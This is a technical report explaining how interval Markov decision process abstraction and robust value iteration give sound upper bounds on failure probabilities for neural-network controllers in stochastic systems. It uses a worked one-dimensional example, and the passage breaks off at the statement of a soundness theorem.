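# Interval Markov decision process abstraction for neural-network controllers in stochastic systems

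## The problem: a neural controller in a continuous, random environment

Interval Markov decision process abstraction is a method for proving an upper limit on the probability that a system steered by a neural network reaches an unsafe state. It applies to trained networks that repeatedly choose actions as a physical situation develops, such as pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, or advising a pilot to climb. These networks are usually trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward). Each contains thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can tell how it will behave by inspecting them. The method takes the network unchanged, together with a mathematical model of its surroundings, and returns a number such as 0.05 with a proof that the probability of failure in that model is no higher.

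Interval Markov decision process abstraction combines two older techniques. Probabilistic model checking computes exact probabilities in models with finitely many states, and neural network verification computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole set of inputs. Neither is enough alone, because a physical system has a continuum of states and because knowing a network's output at one moment is little help in predicting where the system will be ten moments later.

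### The closed loop

At each time step the system has a state x, which is a list of real numbers. For the pole on the cart, these are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The neural policy (the trained network under verification) maps the state to an action. The action and the laws of motion produce the next state, which becomes the policy's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. In this report, "the concrete system" means the whole loop, with the neural policy inside the original continuous-state system.

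Apart from chance, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) verified networks that tell an aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. One of their five state variables is the previous advisory.

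### Where the randomness comes from

The policy itself can be a source of randomness. Many reinforcement learning methods train networks that output a probability for each action, and the controller then samples an action from those probabilities. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) give several reasons for using such policies, including incomplete observation of the environment and the need to balance several objectives. The network's last layer produces one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The environment in their model is deterministic, so taking action a in state x leads to exactly one next state, E(x, a). The probability P(x, x′) of moving from x to x′ is therefore the sum of the policy's probabilities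 in state x for all actions a with E(x, a) = x′.

Randomness can also enter between the controller's decision and its effect. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) added a fault model to a deterministic policy. The fault model assigns to each intended action a probability distribution over the sequences of actions that are actually executed. An actuator that drops commands executes nothing with probability p. A "sticky" actuator executes the action twice with probability p, and their experiments set p to 0.2. Similarly, in the aircraft model of Katz and colleagues, the aircraft accelerates against its advisory 20% of the time, to allow for a pilot who responds wrongly.

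Then there is noise in the motion itself, such as wind or friction. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, write the general form as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ),

where u is the control input and w is a disturbance drawn afresh at every step from a fixed distribution. If w varies continuously, the next state can land anywhere in a continuum, and the probability of hitting any single point is usually zero. One then has to speak of the probability of landing in a set B. The transition kernel T(B | x, u) gives that probability: it is the total probability of all disturbances w for which f(x, u, w) lies in B.

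The physical source of the randomness matters less for the mathematics than the number of possible outcomes, because finitely many outcomes per step can be handled with sums, while a continuum requires integrals. In the aircraft model, the intruding aircraft's acceleration is noise in the dynamics, but it takes only three equally likely values, so mathematically it resembles a faulty actuator more than wind.

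### The failure probability

Fix a set of failure states and a horizon of k time steps. The failure probability Fail(k, x) is the probability that the concrete system, started at x, visits a failure state at some point within k steps, the start included. With finitely many outcomes per step it obeys a recursion:

- Fail(k, x) = 1 if x is a failure state.
- Fail(0, x) = 0 if x is not a failure state.
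- Otherwise Fail(k, x) = Σ P(x, x′) · Fail(k − 1, x′), where the sum runs over the states x′ that can follow x.

The third line covers states that are still safe. To fail within k steps from such a state, the system must move to a next state and then fail from there within k − 1 steps.

Under continuous noise, the sum becomes the expected value of Fail(k − 1, x′), with x′ drawn from the transition kernel. Computing even the two-step failure probability requires the one-step failure probability at every point where the noise might put the system, and then an integral over all those points. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, describe exact computation as generally intractable even for simple linear systems, which is why practical methods use approximations with certified error.

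The same work also explains why a finite horizon is the natural setting for many noisy systems. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so if it is added to the state at each step, the state always has some chance of jumping out of any bounded safe region. Over unlimited time, such a system fails with probability 1 whatever the controller does, so only the probability of failure by a given time is informative.

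### A system small enough to do by hand

We will use a one-dimensional example from here on. The state is a number x. Action L moves the system from x to x − 1 and action R moves it from x to x + 1. The run fails if x ≥ 3 and ends safely if x < 0.

The neural policy has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(y) is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Its two logits are z_R = h and z_L = (1 + ln 3)h. The softmax gives

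P(R) = exp(z_R) / (exp(z_R) + exp(z_L)) = 1 / (1 + exp(h · ln 3)) = 1 / (1 + 3ʰ).

Up to x = 1, the hidden unit is off and the policy chooses each of its two actions with probability 1/2. Beyond that, the probability of the dangerous action R falls as the edge gets closer, reaching 1/4 at x = 2 and approaching 1/10 as x approaches 3. All the randomness here comes from the policy sampling its action.

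Suppose the system starts at x = 1. It can only ever visit 0, 1 and 2 before it stops or fails, so the recursion needs three numbers per step:

| Horizon k | Fail(k, 0) | Fail(k, 1) | Fail(k, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 11/32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 13/64 | 11/32 |

The entry 13/64, about 0.203, is the average of Fail(3, 2) and Fail(3, 0), because the two actions are equally likely at x = 1. None of the calculations so far use an approximation.

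This was possible because the system started from a single state and each step had finitely many outcomes, so it could reach only finitely many states within the horizon. Those states form a Markov chain, a finite set of states with a fixed probability distribution over the next state for each one. With two outcomes per step, 20 steps can lead to about a million different end states if no two paths meet, which a computer can still handle.

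### Why simulation does not settle the matter

The obvious alternative is to run the system many times and count the failures. The formal-methods literature calls this statistical model checking, and Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, set out what it can deliver. To get within ε of the true probability, with at most a chance δ of being further off, it suffices to make

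n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence that comes to 18,445 runs, and for an error of 0.001 to about 1.8 million. The formula does not contain the number of state variables, which is a real advantage of simulation over anything that has to cover the state space, and Budde and colleagues note that it can easily outperform exhaustive tools when a statistical answer is acceptable.

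But the answer is still statistical. At 95% confidence, up to one interval in twenty may miss the true value, and the result doesn't show whether this one does. After a thousand runs without a failure, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which is standard and does achieve its stated confidence, still includes failure probabilities of up to 0.37%. The Wald interval found in most textbooks contains only zero in the same situation. Budde and colleagues found that many existing tools rely on intervals of this weaker kind, and so give wrong results more often than their stated confidence allows.

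Besides, those runs concern one start. A controller has to work from a whole region of starts, and the figure of interest is the worst failure probability in that region. Take every start from 1 up to but not including 2 in the example, with a horizon of two steps. The system fails only by moving right twice, so

Fail(2, x) = 1/(1 + 3ˣ⁻¹) · 1/(1 + 3ˣ).

This equals 1/8 at x = 1 and falls towards 1/40 near x = 2. A tester who computes the exact values at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 finds a maximum of 0.094, a quarter below the true worst case of 0.125. The formula here is short enough to show where the maximum lies, but the formula for a network with hundreds of hidden units is not, and the probability may rise and fall between any two tested points. Each start has its own Markov chain, and there are infinitely many starts, so testing them one by one can't cover them all.

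A sound bound is a number that provably lies on the safe side of the true value. For the starts just described, 0.125 and 0.3 are both sound upper bounds on the two-step failure probability, and so is 1, though it is useless. The tester's 0.094 is closer to the true value than 0.3 but is not sound. (Statisticians use the word differently. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed.) Most of the work in this field goes into making sound bounds tighter. Katz and colleagues show that they can be tolerably tight. In every comparison they report, their bounds were equal to or somewhat above the frequencies from 1,000 simulations.

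Both approaches depend on the accuracy of the model. If real pilots ignore advisories more often than assumed, the simulated frequency and the proven bound both describe a system that differs from the real one.

### From infinitely many states to a finite model

The method covers a region by grouping its states into cells and treating each cell as one state of a finite model. A Markov chain cannot represent the result, because points in the same cell may behave differently. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a slippery square world that has a pit in the middle. An agent moves one unit in the intended direction with probability 70% and in each of the other three directions with probability 10%. In one cell in the bottom left corner, the network outputs "right" at some points and "up" at others, so the finite model has to allow both.

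A Markov decision process (MDP) can do that. Like a Markov chain, it has a finite set of states, but each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over the next state. Fixing a rule for choosing actions turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. In most uses of MDPs, the rule is a plan, and the goal is to find the best one. In verification, the open choices represent information lost when points were grouped into cells, so one assumes an adversary, an imagined opponent who always makes the worst choice. When the policy samples its action, the probabilities also differ between points within a cell, so the model has to be an interval MDP, which stores a range for each probability instead of a single value.

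The method divides the state space into finitely many cells and bounds, for each cell, what the network can output there and where the system can go next. These bounds define a finite model that includes every behaviour of the concrete system and possibly some that the concrete system never shows. Solving the model gives, for each cell, the highest failure probability the adversary can bring about within the horizon, which is a sound upper bound for every starting state in that cell. If the bound is too high to be useful, the method refines the model by splitting cells and solves it again.

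The example has three cells, A = [0, 1), B = [1, 2) and C = [2, 3). Action R shifts A exactly onto B, B onto C, and all of C into failure. Action L shifts C exactly onto B, B onto A, and all of A into the safe stop. Neither action splits a cell across two neighbours, so only the probability the network gives to each action varies within a cell.

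## Interval Markov decision processes and how they are solved

In the running example, the network chooses R with probability exactly 0.5 throughout cell A, in [0.25, 0.5] in B, and in [0.1, 0.25] in C. These ranges follow directly from the formula 1/(1 + 3ʰ), but they are harder to compute for a trained network. L gets the remaining probability, which is 0.5 in A, in [0.5, 0.75] in B, and in [0.75, 0.9] in C. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) stores these ranges, and robust value iteration uses them to compute a bound on the failure probability.

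### The definition

An IMDP has a finite set of states and, for each state s, a finite set of available actions. For each action a in s and each possible next state s′, it gives a lower probability l(s, a, s′) and an upper probability u(s, a, s′), with 0 ≤ l ≤ u ≤ 1. For any one state and action, the lower probabilities must sum to at most 1 and the upper ones to at least 1, since otherwise no probability distribution would fit between them. Γ(s, a) denotes the set of feasible distributions, meaning every distribution p with

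l(s, a, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′) for every s′, and Σ p(s′) = 1.

A step from s consists of a choice of action a, then a choice of distribution p from Γ(s, a), then a random draw of the next state from p.

The example has five states: the cells A, B and C, a failure state and a safe stop. From B, the lower bounds on the transition probabilities are 0.25 for moving to C and 0.5 for moving to A. These add up to 0.75, and the second choice is how to distribute the remaining 0.25.

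An IMDP is an ordinary MDP if l and u coincide everywhere, because each Γ(s, a) then contains a single distribution. It is an interval Markov chain if every state has only one action, as in the example so far. Robust or uncertain MDPs generalise IMDPs by attaching an arbitrary set of distributions to each state and action. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) works at that level of generality and treats IMDPs as one class among several. Intervals can describe only some sets of distributions, but they allow the second choice to be optimised with very little computation.

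### Where the model comes from

Givan, Leach and Dean introduced IMDPs as bounded-parameter MDPs in a 1997 technical report, *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, and published the journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, in 2000. They intended the model for planning when transition probabilities are not known exactly and no prior over them is available. They also intended it for aggregation, where a planner merges many states of a large MDP into one and needs to record that the merged states don't behave identically.

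The method described here developed from the second use, which is detailed in Dean, Givan and Leach (2013), *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, a 1997 conference paper dated by its later posting online. They start from an MDP with finitely many states, but far too many to list, and partition the states into blocks. For two blocks B and C and an action, the lower probability is the smallest probability with which any state in B moves into C, and the upper probability is the largest. A partition is ε-homogeneous if none of these intervals is wider than ε (rewards within a block must also differ by no more than ε). By this measure, the partition in the running example is 0.25-homogeneous, because the widest interval is the one in B.

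Dean and colleagues state as a theorem that value bounds computed on the small interval model also hold for the original MDP. In their experiments, the prototype shrank the models substantially, but the test problems were toy problems, and they called the results "of questionable value". Moving from a huge finite state space to a continuous one needs a separate soundness argument, though the intervals are constructed the same way.

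### Who makes the two choices

When each IMDP state has one action, only the transition probabilities are uncertain. A state needs several actions when it covers regions where the network behaves differently. Bacci and Parker divide a cell into pieces and give the corresponding state one action per piece, so "action 2" means that the system is in the second piece. They number the actions to avoid confusion with the neural policy's commands.

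Suppose we cut B at 1.5, where the network chooses R with probability 1/(1 + √3), about 0.366. State B then has two actions. Under action 1 the probability of R lies in [0.366, 0.5], and under action 2 it lies in [0.25, 0.366]. One can maximise or minimise over the actions and, separately, over the probabilities, which gives four different values for the two-step failure probability from B:

| Over actions | Over probabilities | Value from B, two steps |
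|---|---|---|
| max | max | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| max | min | 0.366 × 0.1 ≈ 0.037 |
| min | max | 0.366 × 0.25 ≈ 0.092 |
| min | min | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 |

In verification the adversary makes both choices, so the relevant values are max–max and min–min. For every starting state in B, the true failure probability is at most the max–max value and at least the min–min value.

The mixed values do not bound the true probability here. At x = 1 the true probability is 0.125, above 0.092, and at x = 1.9 it is about 0.030, below 0.037. Bacci and Parker also note that the max–min value is not a bound, although they suggest that it may still help guide refinement.

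Mixed values are useful for designing a controller. The actions are then real commands chosen by a strategy, and the adversary chooses only the transition probabilities. To avoid failure, the designer chooses actions that minimise the maximum probability of failure over the feasible distributions. To reach a goal, the designer chooses actions that maximise the minimum probability of reaching it, and the resulting strategy achieves at least that value whichever feasible distributions are the true ones.

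### Robust value iteration

The recursion for the failure probability carries over with two maximisations added. Let V₀(s) be 1 for failure states and 0 for all others. Then, for each k ≥ 1, Vₖ(s) is 1 for failure states, and for the rest

Vₖ(s) = max over a of max over p in Γ(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′).

There are only a few actions to compare, but Γ(s, a) usually contains infinitely many distributions. Fortunately the best one for the adversary is easy to find:

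1. Sort the possible next states by their value Vₖ₋₁, with the worst (the highest failure probability) first.
2. Give each next state its lower probability.
3. Hand out the remaining probability from the top of the list, filling each state to its upper probability before going on to the next, until nothing remains.

Suppose an action has three possible next states, with values 1, 0.25 and 0 and probability intervals [0.05, 0.2], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. The lower bounds sum to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to assign. To maximize the expected value, the highest-valued states receive this probability first. The first state receives 0.15 and reaches its upper bound of 0.2. The second receives the other 0.2 and ends at 0.5, and the third stays at 0.3. The maximum expected value is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325. Multiplying each value by its upper bound would have given 0.35, which is too high because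 the upper bounds sum to 1.3. Assigning the remaining 0.35 to the lowest-valued states first gives the minimum, 0.1625.

No other distribution gives the adversary a higher expected value. If a distribution puts less than the upper bound on a high-value state and more than the lower bound on a lower-value state, moving a small probability δ from the second state to the first raises the expected value by δ times the difference between their values. The procedure stops exactly when no such shift is possible.

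To pick the worst MDP in the family, the adversary only needs to know how the states rank by their true values. Dean and colleagues built their algorithm on this observation. Since the true ranking isn't known in advance, the algorithm ranks the states by their current value estimates, picks the worst MDP for that ranking, performs one ordinary update and ranks the states again. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step and credits it to a 2005 paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui on the robust control of MDPs, a standard reference for robust dynamic programming.

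Γ(s, a) is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the best distribution always lies at one of its corners. Checking every corner can be slow because there may be an enormous number of them. With 21 possible next states, each with the interval [1/42, 3/42], there are 3,879,876 corners. This step instead sorts 21 numbers, which takes almost no time.

In the running example, with B as a single cell again, only C has a positive value after one step, because the system can fail immediately only from C, and V₁(C) = 0.25. To compute V₂(B), the possible next states C and A first receive their lower probabilities, 0.25 and 0.5. The free 0.25 then goes to C, because C has value 0.25 and A has value 0. This raises C's probability to 0.5, so V₂(B) = 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. For V₃(C), the free 0.15 goes to the failure state, which has value 1, while B has value 0.125. This gives V₃(C) =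 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.34375. The lower bounds in the last two columns come from assigning the free probability in the opposite order.

| Horizon k | Upper, A | Upper, B | Upper, C | Lower, B | Lower, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.34375 | 0.025 | 0.1225 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.203125 | 0.34375 | 0.04 | 0.1225 |

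The upper bounds equal the exact failure probabilities from the starts 0, 1 and 2, but this is specific to the example. The network is most likely to choose R at the left end of each cell, and a run that starts at a left end always lands on left ends, so the adversary's worst choices match the system's behavior on such a run.

For other starts the bound is loose. From x = 1.5 the true two-step probability is 0.366 × 0.161, about 0.059, less than half of 0.125. Because the IMDP represents all of B as one state, it has a single bound for every start in B, and that bound must also hold at x = 1.

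### A new choice at every visit

The adversary may choose a different distribution each time the run returns to a state. Soundness requires this because the concrete system usually returns to a cell at a different point. If R moved the example system by 1.1 instead of 1, going right and then left from x = 1 would end at 1.1, where the network's probabilities are slightly different.

The adversary often has more freedom than the concrete system. In the example, a run from 1.5 can only return to B at exactly 1.5. This extra freedom doesn't change the worst-case failure probability, because the adversary makes R as likely as possible on every visit to B. It does change the worst-case probability that the system visits A and afterwards fails, all within four steps. Starting in B, the only path that achieves this is B, A, B, C, failure. The adversary sets the probability of L to 0.75 on the first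 visit to B and the probability of R to 0.5 on the second, which gives a bound of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25, about 0.047. In the concrete system, the network receives the same x on both visits, so it can't favour L on one and R on the other. The true worst case is 1/32, about 0.031, at x = 1.

*Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) contrasts two readings of the intervals found in the literature. In the original reading, an IMDP stands for a family of ordinary MDPs, one of which is the true model and stays fixed. In the model-checking literature the paper cites, an adversary picks a distribution at every step. Both readings give the same extreme values for the probability of ever reaching a target, because one MDP in the family is the worst for all states at once. The values can differ when the horizon is finite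 or the property depends on the order of events. The step-by-step adversary has more options, so its upper bound is never lower than the one for a fixed model and is sound under both readings.

With a finite horizon, the best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain, so a designer needs strategies that can change with time. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a paper on a solver of the same name, considers only these time-dependent strategies because more complex ones do not improve the result for reachability.

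### What changes without a horizon

For a horizon of k steps, robust value iteration stops after k updates. For systems with no natural horizon, the quantity of interest is the probability of ever failing. In the running example, the values satisfy V(A) = V(B)/2, V(B) = V(A)/2 + V(C)/2 and V(C) = 1/4 + 3V(B)/4, which gives V(A) = 1/6, V(B) = 1/3 and V(C) = 1/2. Larger models need iteration, which raises the questions of whether the iterates converge and when to stop.

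The original papers avoided both by discounting. In a discounted problem, a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, with γ < 1, so each update multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Verification must count a distant failure as fully as an early one, so it needs γ = 1 and loses this guarantee. Wu and Koutsoukos proved that the iterates still converge when started from zero, rising towards the correct values without overshooting them.

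They also state that the number of iterations is polynomial in the size of the model, which can't be right in general. A chain of thirty states shows why. Each step moves one state forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the first state, and a forward move from the last state is a failure. Failure is certain in the long run, but it takes thirty forward moves in a row, so the value at the first state is still below 0.001 after a million iterations. Getting close to 1 would take on the order of 2³⁰ iterations. The chain's exact probabilities are intervals of width zero, so it is an IMDP.

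The same chain shows why one can't stop iterating just because the values have settled down. After about thirty iterations, no value changes by more than about one part in a billion per iteration. A program that stops when changes fall below 10⁻⁸ would report that failure is almost impossible.

The standard remedy for ordinary MDPs is to run a second iteration from above, starting with 1 in every state except those that can never fail. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes this technique, called bounded value iteration or interval iteration. "Interval" here refers to the bounds on the answer, not to interval probabilities. The true value always lies between the two iterates, so the upper one is a sound bound whenever the iteration stops. In the running example, the bounds for B are 0.203 and 0.594 after 4 iterations, and 0.330 and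 0.339 after 20.

The two sequences meet only if the model has no end components apart from the target and the losing sink. An end component is a set of states in which a run can stay forever under some choice of actions. If A had an extra action that keeps the system in A, the upper value of A would stay at 1, because that action reproduces the old value, and this would keep B and C at 1 as well. The lower values would still converge to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The usual solution, which Wu and Koutsoukos point to, is to find the end components beforehand and merge each into a single state.

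Bahmani and colleagues instead multiply the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 in every iteration. In one of their examples, the lower value settles at 0.1, and without the factor the upper value would stay at 1. With the factor, the upper value eventually drops below 0.1, and the algorithm stops and returns the lower value. They prove that the result never exceeds the true value and can be made as close to it as desired by choosing a factor close enough to 1.

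This suits their setting, where the goal is a guaranteed minimum probability of success. It doesn't transfer directly to failure probabilities, which need a sound upper bound, because the shrunken upper values can fall below the true ones.

Their second algorithm avoids this approximation. It fixes one distribution for each state and action, solves the resulting ordinary MDP by linear programming, uses the values to find the adversary's best response in each state, and repeats until the values stop falling. Each set of allowed distributions has finitely many corners, and no choice of corners recurs before the end, so the procedure terminates with the exact value, apart from rounding. On a model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five rounds. Each round takes more computation than an update of value iteration, but the total running times were similar.

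### Temporal-logic properties

Some requirements go beyond avoiding failure. For example, a drone might have to keep returning to its charging station, or visit two sites in a given order. Engineers write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The somewhat larger class of ω-regular properties contains every property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise.

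To solve for such a property, one translates it into an automaton that reads the run, then builds a product model whose states pair an IMDP state with an automaton state. For "visit A and afterwards fail", the automaton only tracks whether the run has visited A. Each cell therefore appears twice in the product, once for each case, and the problem becomes one of reaching a failure state marked as having visited A. Gracia and Lahijanian use this method for LTL on finite runs, where a deterministic automaton always exists, and solve the product by robust value iteration.

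Infinite runs are harder to analyse because the result can depend on whether the adversary can rule out a transition completely. If a transition has the interval [0.01, 0.3] and the run returns to the transition's source state infinitely often, the transition eventually happens with probability 1. If the interval is [0, 0.3], the adversary can choose zero every time, so the transition may never happen. Bahmani and colleagues call an IMDP stable if every interval either has a lower bound above zero or is [0, 0]. In a stable IMDP the adversary cannot change which transitions are possible, so one can find where a property holds with probability 1 by ignoring the intervals and analysing an ordinary MDP with the same transitions.

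Stability also determines which automata one may use. Deterministic automata for LTL formulas can be exponentially larger than nondeterministic ones, which have several possible moves and accept a run if some sequence of moves accepts it. In a product model, these moves must be chosen without seeing the future. Some nondeterministic automata, called good-for-MDPs, allow this without distorting the probabilities as long as the environment is purely random. Bahmani and colleagues prove that these automata remain correct for stable IMDPs. Unstable IMDPs require good-for-games automata, whose moves can be chosen correctly even against an opponent who reacts to them.

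Deciding where a property holds with probability 0 or 1 takes polynomial time for a stable IMDP with a good-for-MDPs automaton. For IMDPs in general, the same problem is EXPTIME-complete when the property is given as a nondeterministic Büchi automaton (the standard kind for infinite runs), and 2EXPTIME-complete when it is given as an LTL formula. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) had already solved the general case by reducing it to a stochastic game between the strategy and the adversary.

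Neural policies that sample their actions tend to satisfy the stability condition because the softmax function never assigns an action a probability of exactly zero. Bacci and Parker include the condition in their definition of an IMDP, although they consider only finite horizons and so don't need it for this purpose. The condition can fail when the intervals come from coarse estimates of where noise might carry the system, because some cells can then be reached in one step from one part of a cell but not from another.

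### Solvers

Bacci and Parker added robust value iteration to PRISM, a general-purpose probabilistic model checker, and used the extended tool to solve their models. Most of the running time went into building the IMDP rather than solving it.

Models of systems with continuous noise take more computation to solve, because noise can carry the system from one cell into many others. Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms on a drone model with 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions, or about 6,000 per state. IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia library designed for such models, computes reachability probabilities and discounted rewards. The strategy and the adversary can each maximize or minimize these values. State updates within an iteration are independent, so the library can run them in parallel on many processor cores or a graphics card. Its developers report that it needed substantially less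 time and memory than existing tools on their test models. Other options are Storm, which like PRISM is a general probabilistic model checker, and IMPaCT, which also constructs the IMDP from a description of the continuous system.

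## From continuous states to finitely many cells, and why the bound is sound

In the running example, each action moves a cell exactly onto another cell. Realistic dynamics stretch and tilt regions, so the set of states reachable from a cell rarely lines up with cells chosen in advance. The finite model then has to enclose that set, and the proof of the bound has to account for this over-approximation.

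### Shapes for cells

An abstract domain is the family of shapes that cells may take. The simplest is the box, which gives each state variable its own interval. Boxes take little memory and are quick to compare, but they cannot represent dependencies between variables.

Suppose a car follows another at a distance of exactly 5 metres, and the rear car is somewhere between positions 0 and 10. The front car is then between 5 and 15. The smallest box around these states also contains the state with the rear car at 10 and the front car at 5, which is a crash. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) had this problem with a trained cruise controller in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*. Their boxes grew until they included a distance of zero, but the distance stayed positive with octagons.

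An octagon also bounds the sum and difference of every pair of variables. In the example, the bounds on the difference recover the 5 metres and exclude the crash. With n variables, a box has 2n bounds and an octagon has 2n², so the pole on a cart, which has four variables, needs 8 bounds for a box and 32 for an octagon.

Template polyhedra include both shapes as special cases. A template Δ is a finite set of directions, each given by a vector δ, and the scalar product ⟨δ, x⟩ measures how far the state x lies in direction δ. The tightest template polyhedron around a set X is

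⋂ { x : ⟨δ, x⟩ ≤ ρ(δ) }, taken over all δ in Δ, where ρ(δ) = sup { ⟨δ, y⟩ : y in X }.

For each direction, we find how far X extends and cut off everything beyond that. In the two-car example, the direction (1, −1) measures the rear position minus the front position. This difference is −5 throughout X, so ρ(1, −1) = −5, and the polyhedron keeps only states in which the rear car is at least 5 metres behind. The resulting polyhedron always contains X and is the smallest one with the same directions.

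A template can also leave variables out. For the pole on a cart, Bacci and colleagues used eight directions involving only the pole's angle and angular velocity, because the cart's position has no bearing on whether the pole falls. Bacci and Parker require templates that bound every variable, because their refinement method must be able to split a cell along any direction of the template. Each direction requires solving an optimisation problem for every new cell, so extra directions are worthwhile only if they exclude states that matter to the analysis.

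### A fixed grid or an unfolding

One method is to fix the cells before analysing the dynamics. *StocHy* (2019), a paper on a verification tool of the same name, describes uniform grids and adaptive ones, which split cells until the approximation error is small enough. The tool then computes the probability of moving from each cell into every other. A grid covers only a bounded part of the state space, so the model needs an extra state for everything outside. This state must count as unsafe unless leaving the grid is known to be harmless.

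The same grid works for every initial state and every time horizon, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 intervals per variable, the grid has 2,500 cells for two variables and 6.25 million for four.

The other way is to build cells only where the system might go. Bacci and Parker begin with the region of possible initial states. They divide each cell into pieces and, for each piece and action, compute a new cell that contains every state the action can lead to. They repeat this for k steps. The number of cells in this k-step unfolding can grow very quickly. With two actions and two pieces per cell, each cell has up to four successors, so ten steps can produce about a million cells.

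The cells of an unfolding may overlap. When a new cell lies entirely inside an old one, Bacci and Parker can discard the new cell and redirect its incoming transitions to the old one. This is sound because the old cell's bound holds for all its points, including those in the new cell, but it loses precision. In the running example, the cell [1.3, 1.7) has a two-step bound of 0.081 on its own. Merging it into B = [1, 2) raises the bound to 0.125, because it must now also hold at x = 1.

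(The old cell must also have at least as many steps still to explore as the new one. This is automatic if the unfolding finishes each time step before starting the next.)

Partial overlaps don't allow merging, so the unfolding explores the shared states twice. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021), a doctoral thesis that covers the same methods, lists removing these overlaps as future work.

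On a fixed grid, the successors of a cell usually overlap several cells. Suppose action R moved the example system by 1.1 instead of 1. It would take A = [0, 1) to [1.1, 2.1), which lies partly in B and partly in C. The network chooses R with probability 0.5 everywhere in A, and R takes each point of A to only one of the two cells. Both transitions therefore need the interval [0, 0.5], so that the adversary can send the whole 0.5 to either cell. These intervals also allow it to send 0.25 to each, which no point of A does. An unfolding avoids this by making [1.1, 2.1) a separate cell.

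Grids are still the usual choice when the noise is continuous, because a single step can then lead almost anywhere, so an unfolding has few unreachable states to leave out. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) handles such systems by measuring the error of the finite approximation and including it in the IMDP as uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

### Enclosing the dynamics and the policy

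Bacci and Parker build the IMDP from two enclosures, one for the environment and one for the network. Here q is a cell, E(x, a) is the state that follows x under action a, and π(x, a) is the probability that the neural policy chooses a in x.

An environment abstraction is a function Ê that maps each cell q and action a to an abstract successor, a cell Ê(q, a) that contains the true successor E(x, a) of every state x in q.

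In the bouncing-ball model of Bacci and colleagues, each step changes the height by 0.1 times the velocity, and gravity lowers the velocity by 0.981. If a ball starts with a height between 5 and 9 metres and an upward velocity between −1 and 1 metres per second, the smallest box around its possible successors has heights from 4.9 to 9.1 and velocities from −1.981 to 0.019. This box contains the state (4.9, 0.019), which the ball cannot reach in one step. A ball with that final velocity was moving upwards at 1 metre per second, so it must now be at 5.1 metres or higher. An octagon around the same successors excludes that state. Both shapes satisfy the definition, which does not limit how many impossible states an abstract successor may contain.

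For linear dynamics, an optimiser can find the tightest template polyhedron directly. For non-linear dynamics, Bacci and colleagues divide the relevant variables into small intervals and use interval arithmetic to enclose the possible outputs for each. Narrower intervals give a tighter enclosure but make the optimisation problem larger.

Evaluating the dynamics only at the corners of a box doesn't always bound the successors of the whole box. Bacci describes the successors of the corner points as enclosing all the others, which is true of monotone dynamics but not of x ↦ x², which maps both ends of [−1, 1] to 1 and the midpoint to 0.

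A policy abstraction gives each cell q and action a two numbers, π_L(q, a) and π_U(q, a), with

π_L(q, a) ≤ π(x, a) ≤ π_U(q, a) for every x in q.

For a trained network, one computes these numbers with the verification techniques of the next section.

To combine the two enclosures, divide q into pieces q₁, …, q_m. As before, the IMDP has one action j for each piece. The probability interval for moving from q to q′ under action j has the endpoints

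P_L(q, j, q′) = Σ π_L(qⱼ, a) and P_U(q, j, q′) = Σ π_U(qⱼ, a),

where both sums run over the actions a with Ê(qⱼ, a) = q′. The sums are necessary because two actions can lead to the same cell. If L and R did so from B, their intervals [0.5, 0.75] and [0.25, 0.5] would add up to [0.75, 1.25], and one would cap the upper end at 1.

Finally, a cell counts as a failure state of the IMDP if it contains any failure state of the concrete system.

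### Why the bound holds

Let Vₖ(q) be the max–max value of cell q after k steps of robust value iteration. The soundness theorem of Bacci and Parker is that

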